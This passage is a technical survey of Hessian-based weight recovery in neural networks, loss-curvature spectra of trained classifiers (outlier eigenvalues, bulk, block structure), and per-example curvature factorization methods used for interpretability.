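In the 2022 paper, Fornasier and colleagues proved that this method can recover the directions of a network with many more hidden units than inputs. The theorem covers a single output that adds up m hidden units with equal weight. It uses Hessians from many inputs rather than many outputs, but the algebra is the same, because moving to a new input also changes the coefficients of the factors wⱼwⱼᵀ. The main conditions are:

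- The weight vectors point in random directions, so that no two are nearly parallel.
- The activation function is smooth and the biases are small, within about ±0.6 for tanh.
- The Hessians vary in m independent ways as the input changes.
- The number of hidden units is known, and m log² m is at most a constant times d².

With high probability, the recovered directions are then correct up to sign, with an error that shrinks as the derivative estimates improve. The researchers determine the signs from third derivatives, which contain three factors of w and so change sign when w does. They then obtain first estimates of the biases from the second derivatives and refine those estimates by gradient descent.

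Fornasier and colleagues assume that the Hessians vary enough, and leave open how to prove this for their random networks. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the search is fast, though the computation grows only polynomially when m is roughly proportional to d. For wider networks, the search may also stop at vectors that are not hidden directions, and distinguishing these from the hidden directions is the hard part of the problem.

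This hardly mattered in their experiments. On tanh networks with 50 inputs and 1,000 hidden units (the theoretical limit is 1,225), the method recovered all the weights and biases in ten repetitions. It used about 3,900 Hessians, and finding the weights took less than two minutes. Training a second network of the same shape to imitate the first failed at this size, even with 50 minutes and several learning rates. However, the networks had random weights, which may suit the theory better than trained weights. Training can produce groups of nearly parallel hidden directions, which are harder to separate.

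### Entangled weights in deeper networks

In deeper networks, the directions that the outputs share depend on the input from the second layer on. Fornasier and co-authors call them entangled weights, because they combine the weights of several layers. For unit i in layer ℓ, the entangled weight is

vᵢ(x) = W₁G₁(x) W₂G₂(x) … Wℓ₋₁Gℓ₋₁(x) wᵢ

where wᵢ is the unit's own weight vector, the columns of each W are the weight vectors of an earlier layer, and each G is a diagonal matrix of that layer's slopes φ′. Suppose a second-layer unit adds two first-layer units with weight vectors (1,0) and (1,1). At an input where the slopes of those units are 1 and 0.5, its entangled weight is (1,0) + 0.5(1,1) = (1.5, 0.5). At an input where both slopes are 1, it is (2,1).

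Hessians from widely separated inputs therefore no longer lie in one small span. We can instead sample inputs close to a single point x*, where the entangled weights are nearly constant, and estimate the span at x*. Even a very large sample can give a slightly tilted estimate, because the Hessians do not generally spread evenly around that span, as Fornasier and colleagues explained in 2019.

Several outputs help because each input then provides several Hessians built from the same directions. In *Stable Recovery of Entangled Weights*, Fiedler, Fornasier and colleagues (2021) flatten the Hessians of all outputs at all sampled inputs into one matrix, take its SVD, and keep as many singular vectors as the network has units. They then run the subspace power method on the span of these vectors and group the vectors it returns into clusters, one for each unit.

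They tested this on random tanh networks with two to four layers, 100 inputs and ten outputs. With fewer than 1,000 units in total, the method usually found every entangled weight to within a distance of 0.05 and returned no false directions. Above 1,000 units, it began to fail. When they varied the numbers of inputs and outputs, this threshold stayed close to the number of inputs times the number of outputs. Depth and the relative widths of the layers made little difference. Their explanation is that a unit may barely affect one output near x*, but is much less likely to barely affect all of them.

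The outputs also help assign directions to layers. In these networks, each output applies its own activation function, so it has one direction that no other output shares. Fiedler and colleagues leave out one output at a time and recompute the span. The direction that disappears belongs to the omitted output, while directions from earlier layers remain. They identify the first layer using Hessians at inputs far from x*, because only first-layer directions stay the same there. These two tests are enough for networks of up to three layers, but they have no reliable way to separate the middle layers of deeper networks.

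These methods don't work for ReLU networks, because their input Hessians are zero almost everywhere. For transformers with smooth activation functions, one can treat many layers as a single function. Fitting a one-hidden-layer model with squared activations to that function's second derivatives amounts to decomposing its Hessian tensor.

### Recovering the weights of trained transformer layers

In August 2026, Hasan and Vassilev reported testing joint factorization on trained networks. They trained six small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, three with GELU and three with SiLU, a similar smooth activation function. They then tried to recover the first-layer weight directions of the last block's feed-forward network, which has 64 inputs and 128 hidden units. The experiment is useful for interpretability because these weights, which anyone with access to the network can read directly, provide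 a known answer for checking the factorization.

The procedure begins with a random activation vector, at which finite differences give the Hessians of all 64 outputs. Hasan and Vassilev combine these with random weights into 16 projected Hessians H₁, …, H₁₆. They then look for 128 unit vectors uⱼ and coefficients aₜⱼ that minimize

Σₜ ‖Hₜ − Σⱼ aₜⱼuⱼuⱼᵀ‖²

plus a small penalty on large coefficients. The search adjusts the directions and coefficients together by gradient descent from three random starting points and keeps the solution that best reproduces the Hessians. The true weights play no part in this choice.

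To score the result, they matched each recovered direction with a different true one so as to maximize the average cosine similarity, ignoring sign. The average was 0.919 for the GELU networks and 0.940 for the SiLU networks, whereas random directions would score about 0.3 after the same matching. The similarity was above 0.9, an angle of less than 26 degrees, for 87 percent of the GELU directions and 91 percent of the SiLU directions. Most directions are clearly recognizable, though not exact. When they repeated the procedure in all four blocks of one GELU network, the averages were between 0.889 and 0.939.

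#### Why 16 Hessians can be enough

Sixteen Hessians span at most 16 dimensions, while the 128 matrices wⱼwⱼᵀ span 128. The span of the sampled Hessians will therefore generally not contain any of the matrices wⱼwⱼᵀ, which the subspace power method is meant to find. That method would need Hessians from at least two points, because the 64 outputs give only 64 Hessians at each point. Joint factorization can use fewer because it fits all the Hessians at once with the same 128 rank-one matrices.

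Counting unknowns gives a lower limit on the number of Hessians needed to recover the directions. A unit vector in 64 dimensions has 63 free parameters, so 128 directions have 128 × 63 = 8,064. Each Hessian adds 128 unknown coefficients and provides 64 × 65/2 = 2,080 independent entries. With four Hessians there are 8,576 unknowns and only 8,320 entries, so at least five are necessary.

Having enough entries does not guarantee that they determine the directions. Hasan and Vassilev prove that if every small change to the directions and coefficients alters at least one Hessian to first order, then no other solution close to the true one fits equally well, apart from reordering the directions or flipping their signs. This result is local, so it does not rule out a very different set of directions that also fits.

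They checked the condition numerically in all six networks. It held with 8, 16 and 32 Hessians, but the problem was much more sensitive with 8. The condition number in the table measures this sensitivity by comparing the small changes that affect the Hessians most with those that affect them least. When it is high, small errors in the Hessians can cause large errors in the directions. The condition numbers are averages over three networks, and the similarities come from one network for each activation function.

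| Projected Hessians | GELU: average similarity | GELU: share above 0.9 | GELU: condition number | SiLU: average similarity | SiLU: share above 0.9 | SiLU: condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.53 | 0% | condition fails | 0.52 | 0% | condition fails |
| 8 | 0.84 | 66% | 90 | 0.75 | 36% | 196 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 87% | 26 | 0.94 | 92% | 45 |
| 32 | 0.93 | 88% | 16 | 0.96 | 95% | 23 |

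For each activation function, recovery improves as the condition number falls, but the condition number does not explain the difference in recovery between the two functions. Hasan and Vassilev write that SiLU's higher condition numbers are consistent with slightly lower recovery, yet their results show higher recovery for SiLU with 16 or more Hessians.

With four Hessians, the search could reproduce the matrices closely and still return the wrong directions. A small reconstruction error is therefore not evidence that a joint factorization has found a network's real hidden units. This is a serious problem when the true directions are unknown, because reconstruction error is often the only measure available.

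More accurate Hessians would not help much. When Hasan and Vassilev used exact Hessians for one GELU network, the average similarity rose only from 0.920 to 0.934, and the share above 0.9 stayed the same. Most of the remaining error must come from the factorization. One likely reason is that all the Hessians are taken at a single point, where units with φ″ close to zero contribute almost nothing to any output's Hessian. Hessians at additional points could reveal these units.

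#### What access the method needs

Hasan and Vassilev assume that one can feed any vector into the feed-forward network, after layer normalization, and read its raw output. Ordinary users of a model cannot do this because they control only the input image or text and see only the final output. The method also requires knowing the activation function and the number of hidden units.

As a further test, they replaced the feed-forward network with one that used the recovered directions, keeping these fixed and fitting the remaining parameters to 12,000 input-output pairs. With this replacement, the classifier made the same prediction as the original on 92.8 percent of test images for GELU and 95.0 percent for SiLU, and its accuracy fell by 1.2 and 0.6 percentage points, respectively. They do not report the same test with random directions. The comparison with the true weights is stronger evidence,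 because 128 random directions in a 64-dimensional space might also allow a good fit.

The method does not yet apply to the gated units in many current language models. For a unit with weight vectors w and r, a factorization into single directions would have to split the interaction term into two squares, such as those along w + r and w − r. It would then return combinations like these instead of w and r. Hasan and Vassilev leave the richer factorization that gated layers need to future work.

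## Why parameter curvature concentrates in a few class-related directions

A network's outputs share curvature directions in input or activation space because of its hidden units. In parameter space, where most researchers study the Hessian of the training loss, the best-known pattern is that a trained classifier's Hessian typically has a few large eigenvalues, often about as many as there are classes, and very many near zero. This pattern comes mainly from the classes.

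In 2016 and 2017, Sagun and several co-authors studied networks with thousands of parameters and found that the Hessian of the loss had a few large eigenvalues, with most of the rest near zero. Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, found the same pattern in VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million parameters. After the network was trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each, the Hessian of its training loss had about ten isolated eigenvalues ("outliers") and a continuous group centred on zero (the "bulk"). The eigenvalues had a similar distribution when the loss was computed on test images.

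### How softmax and clustered gradients produce the pattern

The large eigenvalues can arise from the Gauss-Newton term alone, which for one example is Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J. Its middle factor, the softmax matrix, has one row and one column per class. For three equally likely classes, its diagonal entries are 2/9 and its other entries are −1/9. Multiplying either (1,−1,0) or (1,1,−2) by this matrix scales it by 1/3, so both are eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1/3. The third eigenvector, (1,1,1), has eigenvalue 0 because raising all the logits equally does not change the probabilities. With C equally likely classes, one eigenvalue is 0 and the other C − 1 are 1/C.

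This limits each example to C − 1 curved directions, but every example could have different ones. The total number of large eigenvalues is small only if the examples share directions. Suppose the gradient of logit k with respect to the parameters is the same vector cₖ for every example, and that c₁, c₂ and c₃ are perpendicular and all have length s. The Jacobian J, whose rows are these vectors, maps c₁ − c₂ to s²(1,−1,0). The softmax matrix multiplies this by 1/3, and Jᵀ maps the result to (s²/3)(c₁ − c₂), so the Gauss-Newton term has eigenvalue s²/3 along c₁ − c₂. The same calculation gives eigenvalue s²/3 along c₁ + c₂ − 2c₃. Every direction perpendicular to these two has eigenvalue zero, however many parameters there are.

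Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, measured whether logit gradients cluster by logit. They found that gradients of the same logit on different examples had high cosine similarity, which was slightly higher when both examples belonged to that logit's class. Gradients of different logits were nearly perpendicular. These results held for fully connected and convolutional networks, for ReLU and tanh, and before and after training.

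Logit gradients partly cluster even before training, and the last layer shows why. Logit k is the dot product of its own weights with the features h that enter the layer, so its gradient is h for those weights and zero for the other logits' weights. Within this layer, gradients of different logits are therefore perpendicular, and gradients of the same logit on two examples are as similar as the examples' features. ReLU features are never negative, which makes them more alike. For example, two long vectors of independent standard Gaussian numbers have a cosine similarity of about 0.32 after each passes through a ReLU.

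Fort and Ganguli built a random model to test whether clustering is enough to explain the spectrum. It had 300 examples, ten classes and 1,000 parameters. Each logit gradient was the sum of a random vector for its logit and a smaller random residual, scaled to give a cosine similarity of 0.67, as in real networks. The resulting Hessian had nine large eigenvalues and a bulk. The top ten eigenvectors accounted for 71 percent of the loss gradient's squared length, similar to what Gur-Ari and co-authors had seen in real training. The residuals produce the bulk because they point in many different directions. If they are too large, the bulk spreads until the large eigenvalues no longer stand out.

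The model also reproduces the rise and later fall of the largest eigenvalue during training. Growing logit gradients raise the eigenvalue, while increasingly certain predictions lower it by shrinking the softmax matrix. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the matrix has eigenvalues of about 0.029, 0.010 and 0. Fort and Ganguli left the output-curvature term out of the model, so their result shows that first derivatives can produce the pattern, but not that output curvature is small.

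### Whether there are C − 1, C or C² large eigenvalues

Fort and Ganguli's model gives C − 1 large eigenvalues, but researchers often count C in real networks. The clustered part of the model cannot produce the extra eigenvalue, because the softmax matrix maps (1,…,1) to zero, which limits that part to rank C − 1. This limit holds whatever the lengths of the class vectors, although Fort and Ganguli suggest that different lengths would produce the extra eigenvalue. An extra eigenvalue can arise if the logit gradients also depend on the example's true class.

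Papyan's analysis allows for this dependence. It starts from the identity

diag(p) − ppᵀ = Σₘ pₘ(p − eₘ)(p − eₘ)ᵀ

where eₘ has a 1 in position m and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying p − eₘ by Jᵀ gives the gradient that the loss would have if the example's label were m. The Gauss-Newton term is therefore a weighted average of products ggᵀ, where each g is the gradient for one example and one hypothetical label. Papyan groups these gradients by true class and hypothetical label and splits the matrix accordingly:

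- The average gradient for each true class produces the C outliers. The largest outlier comes from the part that the class averages have in common.
- Differences between hypothetical labels within a true class produce a "mini-bulk" of roughly C² smaller eigenvalues.
- Variation among examples with the same true class and hypothetical label produces the main bulk.

If every example had the same Jacobian, the network were nearly certain of every correct answer, and the weights were equal, the average for class c would be the gradient of logit c minus the mean gradient of the other logits. These C averages would add up to zero, so only C − 1 of them would be independent. The number of independent averages reaches C when the Jacobian differs between classes.

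Papyan tested the split on a VGG11 trained on CIFAR-10 by subtracting one part at a time and recomputing the spectrum. Each of the three subtractions removed the expected group of eigenvalues. But the mini-bulk is much less robust than the C outliers. It was visible only on a logarithmic eigenvalue scale, at smaller eigenvalues than the main bulk, and it merged with the main bulk as the number of examples grew. Because the split is exact algebra, the subtractions show which gradients produce each group, but not why the class averages are large.

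### The shape of the large eigenvectors

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Dissecting Hessian*, studied the Hessian's eigenvectors one layer at a time. For one example in a ReLU network, a layer's Hessian is exactly M ⊗ xxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and M is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the layer's output. They approximate the average of this product over examples by the product of the averages, E[M] ⊗ E[xxᵀ], as K-FAC does.

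The average of xxᵀ was close to rank one. Most layers receive their inputs from a ReLU, so the mean input x̄ is large compared with the variation around it. The squared cosine between x̄ and the first eigenvector of the average of xxᵀ averaged 0.997, and the contribution of the mean was on average 12 times the largest eigenvalue of the covariance. The layer's top eigenvectors should therefore be close to u ⊗ x̄, where u is an eigenvector of the average M. Reshaped to match the weight matrix, such a vector is the rank-one matrix ux̄ᵀ.

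The measured eigenvectors had nearly this form. In LeNet5, a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the largest singular value of a reshaped top eigenvector was usually well over half the vector's length. A step along ux̄ᵀ adds u(x̄·x) to the layer's output. This added term is almost the same for all inputs x that resemble the mean x̄, so the step acts much like a change to the layer's biases. A top eigenvector of a hidden layer therefore doesn't have to correspond to any particular feature of the input.

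This also explains why independently trained networks can seem to have the same curvature directions. For many layers, Wu and colleagues found that the leading eigenspaces of two such networks overlapped most when they kept as many eigenvectors as the layer has outputs. With that many eigenvectors, the vectors u span the whole output space, so the overlap depends only on how similar the two mean inputs are. But in the second layer of an MNIST classifier with 200 units per hidden layer, the nine leading directions, which are the class-related ones, overlapped by only about 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hidden units can appear in any order, so two networks may have the same number of class-related directions without the directions themselves matching.

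Batch normalization can be used to check this explanation, because it shifts each unit's activations to mean zero. When Wu and colleagues applied it after the hidden layers, the average of xxᵀ was no longer close to rank one. The outliers, the overlap between networks and the rank-one shape of the eigenvectors all became weaker.

They also proved that, for the first layer of a large random two-layer ReLU network with Gaussian inputs, the average M is close to ¼W₂ᵀAW₂, where W₂ contains the second layer's weights and A is the average softmax matrix. The factor ¼ arises because two different hidden units are both active on about a quarter of the inputs. The approximation has rank C − 1 because A does, and W₂ determines its leading subspace. After training on real data, the subspace calculated this way still overlapped strongly with the measured one in most settings.

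### Large eigenvalues without clear clusters

Wu and colleagues also found a counterexample to the claim that the large eigenvalues require class clustering. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on MNIST and still found about ten large eigenvalues, even though the gradients clustered by class only very weakly. They conjecture that clustering is sufficient but not necessary.

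Large eigenvalues require the gradients to lie near a low-dimensional subspace, and tight clusters are only one way this can happen. Suppose half the gradients equal c and the other half equal −c. They form no single cluster and their mean is zero, but the average of ggᵀ over the gradients g is ccᵀ, the same as if they all equaled c.

Experiments with random labels show that having ten classes is not enough to produce a gap after the first few eigenvalues. The gap was present before training and after training on true labels, but absent after training on random labels. The softmax matrix still had ten rows in that case, so the gap must also depend on how the network fits the data.

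### Neural collapse as a cause of clustering

In well-trained classifiers with more parameters than they need, the features of all examples in a class often converge to nearly the same vector, and the class means spread out symmetrically. This is called neural collapse, or deep neural collapse when it happens in several layers. It would explain why gradients cluster, because examples with the same activations in every layer also have the same logit gradients. This adds to Papyan's account a reason for the large class averages.

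In *Unifying Low Dimensional Observations in Deep Learning*, Garrod and Keating (2024) derive the Hessian of a collapsed network. They treat the last part of the network as a stack of linear layers and assume that the earlier part can produce any features. For squared error, the Hessian of one of these layers is AᵀA ⊗ E[hhᵀ], where h is the layer's input and A is the product of all later weight matrices. With enough width and a mild penalty on the weights and features, the best solution has perpendicular class means of equal length in every layer. For C classes, each factor then has C equal nonzero eigenvalues, so their Kronecker product has C².

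For ten classes, this gives 100 curved directions per layer. Each has the form μνᵀ, where ν is the mean input to the layer for one class and μ is the mean output for the same class or a different one. The gradient of the prediction error combines only the ten directions in which both means belong to the same class. This agrees with the earlier finding that gradients lie mostly in about as many curved directions as there are classes.

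Garrod and Keating tested the prediction on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a standard image network followed by four linear layers. The predicted vectors quickly became almost exact eigenvectors, with more noise on CIFAR-10. If all 100 eigenvalues are equal, any combination of the vectors is also an eigenvector, so the result supports the predicted subspace more than the individual vectors.

Neural collapse and the dominant mean input are competing descriptions of a layer's inputs. If the class means are perpendicular and equally long, the average of hhᵀ has C equal eigenvalues. Wu and colleagues instead found that the first eigenvalue was usually several times the second. Garrod and Keating's networks had linear final layers and a penalty on the features, both of which favour collapse, so their result may describe ordinary hidden layers less accurately.

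ReLU layers complicate the theory because deep collapse is not optimal in the ReLU version of the model, as Súkeník and co-authors showed. Garrod and Keating's formulas still apply to collapsed ReLU solutions whose features are all nonnegative, if the slope of ReLU at zero is defined as 1. Their result for the whole network's Hessian also requires the number of collapsed layers to become much larger than the number of layers before them.

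### Depth as a source of the gap

*Depth, Not Data* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows that depth can separate large eigenvalues from smaller ones even when the inputs have equal variance in every direction. The paper studies linear networks with N weight layers, trained with squared error to reproduce a linear map that has r equally strong directions. After enough training, r² eigenvalues are about N times as large as the other nonzero eigenvalues. In simulations with two to seven layers, the measured ratio closely matched the number of layers.

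The factor N appears because contributions from different layers add up. If an input direction and an output direction are both in use, a small change in any of the N layers can alter the connection between them. The first layer maps an unused input direction to zero, so only a change to that layer can connect it to an output. Likewise, only a change to the last layer can connect an input to an unused output direction. A network with ten inputs, ten outputs and r = 3 therefore has 9 dominant eigenvalues and 42 smaller ones, and the rest are zero.

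Despite the paper's title, the data still matter in this result, because the number of large eigenvalues depends on the map the network learns, while depth determines the size of the gap. If r were 10 in the same example, all 100 nonzero eigenvalues would be large and there would be no gap among them. Deng and colleagues also assume that the initial weights are aligned with the directions to be learned, which ordinary random initialization does not ensure.

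Garrod and Keating's model contains the same effect. Its C² eigenvalues for a stack of L layers are L times those for a single layer. Depth and collapse can therefore both contribute to the large eigenvalues. However, Wu and colleagues also found large eigenvalues within individual layers, which depth cannot explain because contributions from different layers cannot add up there.

### Why so many eigenvalues are near zero

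The class-based explanations address the few large eigenvalues. The near-zero eigenvalues have other causes, the simplest being a shortage of examples. Each example contributes at most nine curved directions, so CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images give the Gauss-Newton term a rank of at most 450,000. Papyan's network has 28 million parameters, so at least 98 percent of this term's eigenvalues must be zero. Kühn and Rosenow's network has 410,880 parameters, which is below the maximum rank, so the number of examples doesn't force any eigenvalues to be zero.

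The remaining zeros come from redundancy in the parameters, which Singh and colleagues calculated for deep linear networks. Let r be the rank of the matrix E[xxᵀ] for the inputs, K the number of outputs, and q the smallest of r, K and the hidden layers' widths. For squared error, the Gauss-Newton term has rank

q(r + K − q)

The formula assumes that every weight matrix has the highest rank its shape allows, which is typical at random initialization. It gives the number of independent ways to change a K × r matrix of rank q without changing its rank. The Gauss-Newton term thus has one curved direction for each independent change to the function, however many parameters the network has.

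For the whole loss Hessian, Singh and colleagues found the rank

2qM − Nq² + q(r + K)

where M is the sum of the hidden widths and N is the number of weight layers. They proved a slightly larger upper bound, and this exact value matched their experiments at initialization. A linear network with the same layer sizes as Kühn and Rosenow's would have r = 3,072, K = q = 10, M = 256 and N = 3. Its Gauss-Newton term would have rank 30,720 and its loss Hessian rank 35,640, so about 91 percent of the Hessian's eigenvalues would be zero.

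Nonlinear networks have many tiny eigenvalues in place of these exact zeros. In a small ReLU network, Singh and colleagues reproduced the loss Hessian with an error of 0.002 percent using only as many eigenvectors as the linear formula gives. The formula therefore estimates the numerical rank well, but that rank is far too large to explain the class-related outliers, since it allows tens of thousands of nonzero eigenvalues in a network where only about ten might be large.

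Symmetries, which are parameter changes that leave the network's function unchanged, are another way to describe the same redundancy. In a linear network, you can multiply a hidden layer's activations by any invertible matrix and undo this in the next layer. The logits stay the same, so the Gauss-Newton term has no curvature along such a direction. In a ReLU network, you can generally only multiply each hidden unit's activation by a positive factor and divide its outgoing weights by the same factor. With 256 hidden units, this gives 256 flat directions, far too few to account for hundreds of thousands of small eigenvalues.

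Kühn and Rosenow's explanation, published in July 2026, relies on approximate symmetries, which are parameter changes that nearly preserve the network's outputs. For instance, if two ReLU units are active on almost the same examples, mixing them slightly and undoing the mixture in the next layer changes the outputs only for the few examples on which just one unit is active, so the curvature in that direction is small but not zero.

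### Block structure and the number of classes

The Hessian's large entries can also form a simple pattern. If we group the parameters by the unit they feed into, the entries in the diagonal blocks are often much larger than the rest. Ronan Collobert observed this in 2004 and attributed it to the cross-entropy loss. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, argue that a large number of classes is one of the main causes.

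With C classes, a linear classifier at initialization gives each class a probability of about 1/C, so the diagonal blocks of the Hessian are proportional to (1/C)(1 − 1/C) and the off-diagonal blocks to 1/C². The diagonal blocks are therefore larger by a factor of C − 1. In a network with one hidden layer, this ratio also grows with C in the hidden layer's part of the Hessian, but only in proportion to √C. Each off-diagonal block there depends on a sum of C products of output weights, which largely cancel because their signs are random, while each diagonal block depends on a sum of squares. Dong and colleagues prove these rates for random weights and Gaussian inputs, and they find that the hidden layer's blocks behave this way for squared error too. Collobert did not see the structure with squared error, but he tested a problem with only two classes.

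Small off-diagonal blocks can have a large combined effect. For example, in the softmax matrix for C equally likely classes, the off-diagonal entries in each row cancel the diagonal entry when the matrix multiplies (1,…,1), however large C is.

Dong and colleagues describe block structure and eigenvalues as "rather orthogonal" topics, because a change of coordinates can alter one without altering the other. Their account of block structure is therefore compatible with the explanations of the outlier eigenvalues, and it helps explain why optimizers that treat groups of parameters separately can work well. It is also consistent with the strong coupling between layers that Granziol and Juarev measured in a language model, because Dong and colleagues' theorems compare blocks within a layer.

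### How much the output-curvature term contributes

Papyan measured how much output curvature contributes to the loss Hessian of a VGG11 trained on MNIST. Subtracting the Gauss-Newton term from the Hessian removed the outlier eigenvalues. Subtracting the output-curvature term instead kept the outliers but made the bulk much narrower. In this network, the class-related directions therefore came from first derivatives of the logits, while most of the spread among the small eigenvalues came from second derivatives.

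The Gauss-Newton term has no negative eigenvalues, so the output-curvature term must be at least as large as the magnitude of the loss Hessian's most negative eigenvalue. Papyan still found negative eigenvalues after hundreds of passes through the training data, so the output-curvature term had not vanished.

In linear networks, the contribution of the output-curvature term can change during training. In the example with 410,880 parameters, this term raises the rank at initialization from 30,720 to 35,640, an increase of 16 percent. For squared error, Singh and colleagues show that the term depends on the data only through E[(z − y)xᵀ], the average product of prediction errors and inputs. In a linear network without a bottleneck, this average is zero at the best fit even if individual errors remain, so the output-curvature term vanishes, along with the curved directions that only it supplied.

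In a plain ReLU network, the output curvature term is nonzero only between parameters in different layers, so it is absent from Wu and colleagues' measurements within layers and from Garrod and Keating's formula for a single layer. It can also appear within a layer if later layers multiply or normalize activations, the case that Bolshim and Kugaevskikh warn about.

Dong and colleagues' pictures of whole Hessians may show the output-curvature term shrinking during training. In a network with one hidden layer and cross-entropy loss, the block that pairs the two layers' weights had regular stripes at initialization, which faded during training. Output curvature would produce such stripes, because a logit's second derivatives link each hidden unit's incoming weights only to that unit's own outgoing weight. The strength of the stripes depends on the prediction errors, so they would fade as the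 network learns.

Image classifiers may not be a good guide to the size of the non-Gauss-Newton term in language models, because language models cannot predict every next word with certainty. If two words are equally likely to follow a text, the best prediction gives each a probability of ½, and whichever word appears, the error on each logit has magnitude ½. These errors cancel on average if the predicted probabilities are exactly right. Cai and colleagues found persistent negative curvature in their language models, so the cancellation was incomplete there and the Gauss-Newton term alone did not describe all of the loss curvature.

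## Separating computations by grouping curvature across examples

The class-related directions stand out in a loss Hessian because it averages over examples, and many examples share those directions. Directions that matter for only a few examples nearly disappear in the average. Over 10,000 examples, a parameter direction with curvature 1 on every example has an average curvature of 1, while a direction with curvature 100 on one example and 0 on the rest has an average of 0.01. Sorting by eigenvalue puts the second direction far below the first, even though a small step along it changes one prediction a lot.

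Averaging also mixes directions that belong to different examples. Suppose the loss curves only along (1,0) for half the examples and only along (1,1) for the other half, with strength 1 in both cases. The average matrix has rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25). Its main eigenvector is about (1, 0.41), which points exactly halfway between the two directions. We can see the two groups in the separate matrices, each of which has only one curved direction, but not in their average.

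Several methods therefore keep a matrix or a gradient for each example and look for directions that recur. This resembles jointly factorizing several outputs' Hessians, with examples in place of outputs. However, nearly all of these methods use only first derivatives of the outputs.

### Per-example Fisher matrices

For a classifier with parameters θ, the Fisher matrix of a single example x is

F(x) = Σ_y p(y|x) s_y s_yᵀ, with s_y = ∇_θ log p(y|x)

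The sum runs over all classes y, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities, so F(x) does not depend on the correct label. F(x) is the Gauss-Newton term of the example's cross-entropy loss, so it contains no output curvature. The softmax matrix shrinks as predictions become more certain, so examples with less certain predictions tend to have larger Fisher matrices. For a small parameter change δ, ½ δᵀF(x)δ approximates the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new predictions, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

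Matena and Raffel (2023), in *NPEFF*, look for parameter directions g₁, …, gᵣ that many examples share. The name stands for non-negative per-example Fisher factorization, and the method minimizes

Σᵢ ‖Fᵢ − Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ gⱼgⱼᵀ‖², with every Wᵢⱼ ≥ 0

The coefficient Wᵢⱼ is the contribution of direction j to the matrix of example i. Output Hessians can have curvature of either sign, but Fisher matrices have no negative eigenvalues, so here the components can only add up and never cancel. The algorithm has four steps:

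1. For each example, compute the vectors √p(y|x) s_y, whose outer products add up to F(x).
2. Scale all the matrices to the same size, so that a few large ones do not dominate the fit, and keep only the largest entries of each.
3. Update the coefficients and the directions in turn. This takes only dot products between vectors, so the full matrices never have to be formed.
4. Hold the directions fixed, fit coefficients for new examples, and inspect the examples with the largest coefficient for each direction.

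With many classes, this takes a lot of computation. A version that takes less keeps only the diagonal of each Fisher matrix, so each component is a list of importance weights for individual parameters instead of a direction.

Matena and Raffel applied the main version to two BERT language models, one that classifies whether a hypothesis follows from a premise and one that detects duplicate questions. For the first model, they fitted 512 components to 50,000 examples. The top new examples for one component all had a hypothesis that repeated the premise with an extra detail, such as "eating" becoming "eating fruit". In the second model, one component grouped pairs of questions that differed only in the place mentioned. The diagonal version, applied to the image classifier ResNet-50, gave one component for yellow vehicles and another for striped animals, including zebras and fish.

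The researchers tested whether the network uses each direction, since a recognizable pattern in the top examples does not prove that it does. They removed most of the direction's overlap with the other components, moved the parameters a distance of 0.1 along it, and measured how much the predictions changed. In the premise-and-hypothesis model, the step for the median component changed predictions on its top 128 examples 7.6 times as much as on random ones. The top examples also had larger Fisher matrices, but this difference was too small to explain the ratio. The ratios are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried both signs of each step and reported the better one.

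Using the components to repair the model was less successful. Of 48 components that appeared to represent faulty rules of thumb, only four raised accuracy by at least 0.5 percent when the researchers moved the parameters along them.

One test with a known answer used Tracr, a tool that compiles a hand-written program into the weights of a transformer. The program decided whether one simplified sentence, beginning with "all" or "some", followed from another. With 32 components, 30 had top 128 examples that all shared at least one concept from the program. With 128 components, 92 did. This score measures whether a component selects the right examples, but not whether its direction matches the weights that carry out that step of the program.

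The number of components also determines how finely the computations are divided. In the premise-and-hypothesis model, every component from a run with fewer components had at least one counterpart in a run with more, and often several narrower ones. For instance, a component for contradictory words could split into one for colours and one for "cat" against "dog".

### Gradients between pairs of outputs

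A language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens, so a per-example Fisher matrix can have a very high rank. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, use gradients instead of matrices. For each example, they take the gradient, with respect to the parameters, of the divergence between the network's output and a reference output, which is the output for another, randomly chosen example. If the reference were the example's own output, the divergence would be at its minimum and the gradient would be zero.

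By the chain rule, this gradient is Jᵀ times the gradient of the divergence with respect to the outputs. It is a weighted sum of the rows of the example's Jacobian J, so it lies in the space of directions that can have curvature in the Gauss-Newton term. Different reference outputs give different weighted sums. The method, abbreviated L3D, uses no second derivatives.

It works like a sparse autoencoder trained on gradients:

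1. Pair each example in a batch with a random reference and compute the gradient q.
2. Multiply q by a learned matrix V_in to get one number per component.
3. Keep the 10 percent of these numbers with the largest magnitude across the batch and set the rest to zero.
4. Multiply by a second learned matrix V_out to reconstruct q, and adjust both matrices to reduce the reconstruction error as a fraction of the length of q.

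Each column of V_out is a parameter direction, which Chrisman and colleagues call a subnetwork. They require a subnetwork's part in each weight matrix to have low rank, partly to save memory and partly because a computation that handles few features should need few dimensions.

They tested L3D on four small networks whose separate computations they knew or could predict in advance:

| Task of the network | Expected subnetworks | Reconstruction error | Subnetworks found |
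|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce 5 inputs after squeezing them into 2 hidden dimensions | 5 | 19% | One per input, nearly parallel to the true directions |
| Compute 10 linear combinations of 10 inputs | 10 | 6.4% | One per input; the implied coefficients correlate closely with the true ones (r² = 0.92) |
| Compute linear combinations of 30 inputs that switch on in groups of 5 | 6 | – | One per group, with 2 of the 8 allowed left unused |
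| Square each of 5 inputs, with 4 hidden layers | 5 | 32% | One per input |

A high reconstruction error did not prevent recovery. Hasan and Vassilev saw the reverse with four Hessians, where the fit was close but the directions were wrong. In the squaring network, a close fit was impossible because the limit of 10 percent allowed only half a subnetwork per example on average. When the researchers allowed only three subnetworks, each still belonged to a single input, and two inputs were left out.

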